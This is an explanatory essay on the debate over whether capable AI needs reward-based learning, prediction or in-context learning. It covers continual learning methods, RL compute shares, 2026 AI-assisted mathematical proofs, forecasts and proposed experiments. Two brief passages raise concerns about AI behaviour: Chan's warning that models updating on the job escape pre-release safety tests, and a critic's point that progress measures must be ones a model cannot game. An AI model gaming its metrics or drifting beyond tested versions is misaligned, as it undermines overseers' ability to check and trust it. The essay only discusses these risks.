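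*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same idea to a much larger model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. With documents of up to 4,096 tokens converted into adapters, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of their tokens from the preceding words alone, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapters. But this measures recitation, which Patel argues is the wrong goal for learning a job. The developers have not yet tested the system on real tasks.

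Transferring knowledge to the weights in stages could also get round the limit on successive steps. A model might learn about matrices from the first chapter of a textbook, store that knowledge in its weights, and then read about eigenvectors. Each stage would need only a few new steps of understanding. The critics' argument doesn't rule this out, since the weights would be changing. However, at least one critic doubts that a closed group of language models could develop new concepts this way.

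Changing a model's weights to teach it something new can overwrite old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a 2026 talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan proposes that a model which can tell from its context what task it is doing can make more targeted updates. Chan also warns that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a model that stays the same. If a model changes with every job, a safety test before release covers only the version that was released.

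### Weight updates without reward

Updating a model's weights does not require RL. Self-distillation and Doc-to-LoRA both train on the difference between two sets of predictions, and neither requires a score for the outcome. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two Google designs that also update weights without reward. Titans has a memory network that changes its own weights during use, with larger changes for more surprising input, so that it can later recall what it read. Hope extends this to blocks that update at different speeds. In one experiment, a model had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. It lost much of its ability in the first language with ordinary in-context learning, but kept nearly all of that ability with three levels of updating blocks.

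RL is in some ways badly suited to learning on the job. GRPO compares many attempts at the same task, but a lawyer can't argue the same case 16 times. Patel points out that results may also take months or years to arrive. In his one commercial example, Cursor's autocomplete model learns from more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective of predicting which edits users will accept. A single workplace supplies far less data, and a model needs to learn different things in each one.

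Reward could return in two ways. Patel imagines a user who works with an AI for a week and then gives it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The model would distil what it learned only after a thumbs up, so the rating would act as a very coarse reward by selecting which experience changes the weights. He also suggests that a model could build simulations of its work and practise in them, which he calls dreaming and which would be RL in the full sense. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, already does something similar, playing dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. Patel thinks that after two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human beginner. But a business is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and he considers dreaming far more speculative than self-distillation.

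Self-distillation can preserve only what the model learned in its context. If the model spends a week looking for the chemist's better catalyst and finds nothing, it may have learned something useful about what doesn't work, but it has no discovery to transfer to the weights.

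## What each view predicts, and how the predictions have fared

Few people in this dispute have made forecasts that specify a date and a measure, so the table also includes predictions that follow from a view but that nobody stated. It marks which predictions are which. "Reward first" is Sutton's position, "context" is the view that prediction and in-context learning can provide most of what capable AI needs, and "combined" is the view that RL builds on prediction.

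| Prediction | View | Stated or implied | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most training compute will go to learning from experience | Combined, reward first | Stated by Patel, on behalf of people who build on language models | Right so far |
| RL will remain a small finishing touch | Context | Implied | Wrong at the leading developers |
| Base models will match RL-trained ones if they get enough attempts | Context | Implied | Often right after short RL runs, wrong on some purpose-built tasks |
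| Longer contexts will let a model learn a job with fixed weights | Context, combined | Stated as a possibility by Amodei | Undecided |
| RL on checkable tasks will also improve work that is hard to check | Combined | Stated by Amodei | Some improvement reported, size unknown |
| Language models will excel only where outcomes can be computed | Reward first | Implied by Sutton's remarks on mathematics | Partly right |
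| Generative AI cannot make real discoveries | Reward first | Stated by Sutton | Wrong in mathematics |
| Agents that learn from experience alone will overtake language models | Reward first | Stated by Sutton, without a date | Has not happened |

### Where the compute went

The growth of RL is the clearest result. In 2025 Sutton predicted that learners from experience would win, and Patel replied that even people who start from language models expect "the overwhelming amount of compute" to go to such learning eventually. SemiAnalysis estimates that RL and other post-training now take more than half of Anthropic and OpenAI's computing, which fits that expectation but not the picture of RL as the cherry on the cake. The estimates don't help us choose between Sutton's view and the combined view, because the companies are applying this RL to pretrained models, the starting point Sutton objects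 to.

Spending on RL is also a poor guide to what it achieves. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) reports that far more companies selling RL data have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue than he expected. He adds that many researchers think much of the data they buy is very bad, although the leading laboratories still see a clear return on it. If so, better training environments could make RL considerably more productive without increasing its share.

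The prediction about base models has been tested more narrowly. Comparisons that allow hundreds of attempts have mostly used small models and RL runs far shorter than Beam's. The counterexamples, such as the Manufactoria puzzles, come from tasks that researchers designed to be out of reach. We can't infer from either how a frontier model compares with its own base model.

### Work that nobody can replay

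Sutton and Amodei both draw the main line between tasks whose results can be checked and tasks whose results can't. Slow progress on computer use, in which a model operates websites and applications as a person would, suggests that the line is in the wrong place. A developer can easily check whether an order went through or a form reached the tax office, yet in June 2026 *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* described progress on computer use as much slower than in coding. Patel suggests several reasons, including a shortage of good images and video in pretraining. He thinks people underrate another reason, which is that RL requires tasks that can be repeated. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but can't send a thousand agents through the same Amazon checkout, because Amazon would block them.

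Developers get round this by building imitations of Gmail, Slack and other applications, which takes a lot of work. Patel expects quick progress once coding agents can build the imitations themselves, but he sees no similar solution for starting a business or winning an election. The combined view therefore depends on skills transferring from repeatable tasks to unrepeatable ones. Schulman has said that some transfer occurs. Patel, however, remarked of GPT-6 in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". Although this is one user's experience, strong transfer should have closed that kind of gap.

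People who work on the combined recipe also worry about this. In September, Patel asked Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill for the most likely technical reason the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. Millidge answered that models might become extremely good at everything people turn into a benchmark or a training environment, but never generalise beyond it. He thought this unlikely, because RL already generalises to some extent. Schulman thought that models might keep running into the areas where their judgement is weakest or where they can't check their own work well enough.

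The prediction about longer contexts has not been settled yet. Patel wrote in the June essay that an effective context might hold a full week of work by the end of 2027, which is still far short of six months.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Results in mathematics tested the claims about discovery much harder than expected so soon. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem about points in the plane. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within weeks.

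The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2^n steps, and the hypothesis held that for any algorithm the exponent must grow in proportion to n. An algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) grows more slowly than n, refutes it. If the exponent were √n, for example, a puzzle with 10,000 variables would take 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000.

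Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives such an algorithm, which also solves the harder problem of counting the choices that work. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. On October 26, OpenAI published its own refutation in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, together with results on the Kakeya conjecture and quantum chromodynamics. OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

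The discovery has no practical use as it stands. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could hold such a puzzle, so nobody could have found the improvement by running the algorithm and timing it. The evidence is a proof, which fits Sutton's view of mathematics as a special case.

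The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes in a given range. On November 20, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

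### Did the models have new ideas?

The answer varies by result. According to Scientific American, the Navier–Stokes proof used forcing, an approach that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. An earlier result about the Riemann zeta function came out of Claude's unsuccessful attempt to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic presented it as an extension of mathematicians' existing ideas. Both results are real advances, but a critic could call them skilled recombination of existing ideas.

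Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof is harder to describe that way. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he set the direction, combining two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and found the right setting to carry them over to. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. An older proof of a related theorem relies on multiplicity, roughly the number of times something vanishes at a point, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which Alpöge expected to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He says there were tens of such moments.

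Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses the months of expert guidance and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. That is a fair reading of the Riemann proof, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, whose core the model found without human input. Marcus also says that nobody has yet drawn general lessons from the Riemann proof, and Williams agrees that its length and rough state make it impossible to tell how widely its ideas will apply. More is known about the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that AI proved earlier in the autumn. Human experts have worked through that proof, and *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) quotes one mathematician who called the implications "staggering".

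The claim that language models do not find new ideas is therefore false if it covers methods of proof and algorithms. Toby Ord, who also doubts that RL can scale efficiently, makes the narrower claim that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields. The cases above do not refute this claim, because people had posed all of the problems long before.

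### What the results imply for the three views

These discoveries show what systems built on language models can do, but not which part of the training made them possible. Although a proof checker supplies an ideal reward for RL, the published accounts don't support crediting RL with the discoveries. The provenance statement for Anthropic's algorithm identifies the system only as an internal Claude research model. It doesn't describe the model's pretraining or RL, or specify whether the weights stayed fixed while the model worked. The passages of Alpöge's letter that Mowshowitz quotes don't discuss training either.

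Sutton's statement that generative AI cannot make real discoveries now needs at least an exception for mathematics. He could reply that a model with a proof checker is more than generative AI, but a developer can add a checker without abandoning language models.

The results also weaken Sutton's historical argument that starting with human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice. Mathematics has exact rules and automatic checking, the conditions that allowed AlphaZero to do without human games. If human text were a handicap, it should have shown up there first, with a system trained from scratch proving these theorems before a language model, but no such system did. The comparison is uneven because developers have put far more money into language models, so it counts against Sutton's prediction without refuting it.

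"Dead end" can also mean that language models can't learn on the job, which is how Patel sums up Sutton's position. On this view, developers will need a new architecture however far they scale the present one. Proving theorems wouldn't disprove this claim, because a model could prove every open conjecture and still retain nothing from the previous week's work.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Outside forecasters did badly on the mathematics. In July 2026 the forecast on the site Metaculus for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the 2040s, and shortly before the announcement it was still 2035, according to Mowshowitz. He notes that some of these forecasts were out of date because people don't update them continuously. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction,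 gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. One event can't refute a 10% forecast, but the misses were all in the direction of expecting slower progress. The same is true of a remark in the blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem*, written after the unit distance result, that a "huge chasm" separated such conjectures from the Millennium problems.

These forecasts were about what AI would achieve, not how developers would train it, so the misses don't favour any of the three views. They are a reason not to make much of models' failure so far to learn a job, or of what Sutton's agents, which have had far less time and money, haven't yet done.

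### Two readings of the same progress

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind over the three months to mid-November, and published his reasons a week before the Riemann announcement. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

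He begins with evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. He then cites how quickly AI has improved at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium problem in 88 hours.

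The main step in the argument is that AI research suits current models better than mathematics does. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the theory it leads to, while an AI company mostly cares whether a change makes training cheaper or the model better, which it can measure. Patel's example is the transformer, which appeared in 2017. Researchers already knew by then that attention was useful, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher Patel knows, argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Inventing it might have taken only persistence and a wide knowledge of related ideas, and models have plenty of both.

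Patel still doesn't think today's recipe is sufficient. He says that models are worse than people at almost everything and that their weaknesses as learners limit their usefulness, but he now expects AI researchers to find the missing methods. One critic objected that someone must first define a measure of progress that a model can't game. Patel suggested several, including prediction error on unseen text and how fast a system masters a new video game. If he is right, the answer may be a way of learning that neither side has proposed.

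Lambert accepts much of the same evidence but draws a more modest conclusion. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years, because progress there can be measured exactly, in terms such as tokens per second and cost per answer. He also thinks it reasonable to expect AI to automate research on architecture and data selection for the current class of models within two or three years. But he argues that this will not make models "dramatically different in nature", and he expects much of the near-term progress to come from giving existing tools more computing power while they work. He allows that economically valuable superhuman abilities may not appear outside mathematics and coding.

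The Riemann proof came six weeks after Lambert's essay and falls within his exception, so it doesn't count against him. He and Patel disagree about whether better engineering leads to a better kind of learner. It would count against Lambert if AI found a method that let models learn unfamiliar jobs as people do, and against Patel if models still couldn't do this after several years of getting cheaper and faster. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more limited forecast in June (*OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). He did not expect a system in 2026 that could improve a model's capability just by being told to, although he thought "we have the pieces".

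### Tests that would separate the views

Models could go on proving theorems for years without settling how much of their ability came from reward. Four experiments would be more informative.

The first would carry out the linear algebra thought experiment, in which a model trained on text that excludes the subject has to learn it from textbooks well enough to solve hard problems. One copy of the model would have only the textbooks in its context and as much time to reason as it could use. A second copy would also train to predict the textbooks' text, and a third would practise the textbooks' exercises with RL.

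If the first copy did as well as a normally trained model, that would be strong evidence against the critics who say that context can't replace changes to the weights, and against Sutton's demand for lasting change. If the first copy failed and the second succeeded, that would refute the context view's boldest claim but wouldn't support RL. If only the third copy succeeded, that would count against the view that prediction is enough. Removing linear algebra would be difficult because traces of it run through physics, statistics and computer graphics, and any that remained would help the first copy.

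Patel suggests a more extreme version, in which a model trained only on text from before 1700 has to work out general relativity. Success would be very hard to reconcile with Sutton's belief that discovery requires experience of the world, but failure would be weak evidence for it, since Einstein could draw on two centuries of physics that the model would not have seen.

A second experiment would compare the best systems with and without RL at the same total compute, including the compute used to generate training examples and answer questions. Neither the base model nor the examples for the RL-free system could draw on text from models trained with RL. The comparison would also depend on the number of answers. Suppose both systems have the same pretraining, one then uses 30 units of compute on RL, and the other makes up for the lack of RL by generating 8.8 times as many tokens per answer,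 as power sampling did on one mathematics test. If a million ordinary answers take 1 unit, the extra sampling takes 7.8 units per million answers, so the RL system uses less total compute after about 3.8 million answers.

If the RL-free system kept up on long tasks as well as short ones, at realistic volumes of use, RL would be convenient but not necessary, contrary to both Sutton and the strong form of the combined view. If it fell further behind as the budget grew, that would be evidence against the context view. A third system, trained on reward from the start, would test Sutton's own proposal. If it lost at every budget and the gap did not narrow, that would be evidence against his forecast. If it won, the combined view would be wrong about where to begin.

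The third and cheapest experiment would repeat Kwon and colleagues' test of true and false rewards on frontier models. A strong model may see that a program is correct and sensibly ignore a low score, which would look like a failure to learn from reward. Tasks in which only the score reveals what is good, such as guessing an imaginary customer's tastes, would be better.

A model that learns from reward should then do worse with reversed scores than with no scores. If frontier models did not do worse, the idea that in-context learning can take over trial and error would lose most of its support. If they did, researchers should run the same test on each model's base version. An effect that appeared only after RL would favour the combined view, while one already present in a base model trained on no RL-generated text would favour the context view.

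The last experiment would take at least six months. An agent would join a company with its weights fixed, but with notes, search and as long a context as its developers could provide. A second copy would do the same work with its weights updated weekly by self-distillation, and a third would learn through RL from the measured results of its work. All three would be compared with new human employees. The developers would have to keep the same base model throughout, since an upgrade would make it hard to tell whether the agent itself was learning. They would also need to run the experiment at many companies, because one workplace could be unusually easy.

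If the fixed agent improved steadily, at a human pace, for the whole six months, that would count against Sutton, against Javed and against Patel's June essay. If it levelled off after a few weeks while the self-distilled copy kept improving, the context view would be wrong about work, and Sutton would be right that the weights must change but wrong that learning needs reward. If only the third copy kept learning, Sutton would be right on both points.

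Video games offer a quicker version of the same test. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil, who doesn't expect full automation until about 2040, predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. The test would need an unreleased game, because players have already written guides to the existing ones. It would measure how many hours of play a model with fixed weights needs to catch up with a person who started at the same time.
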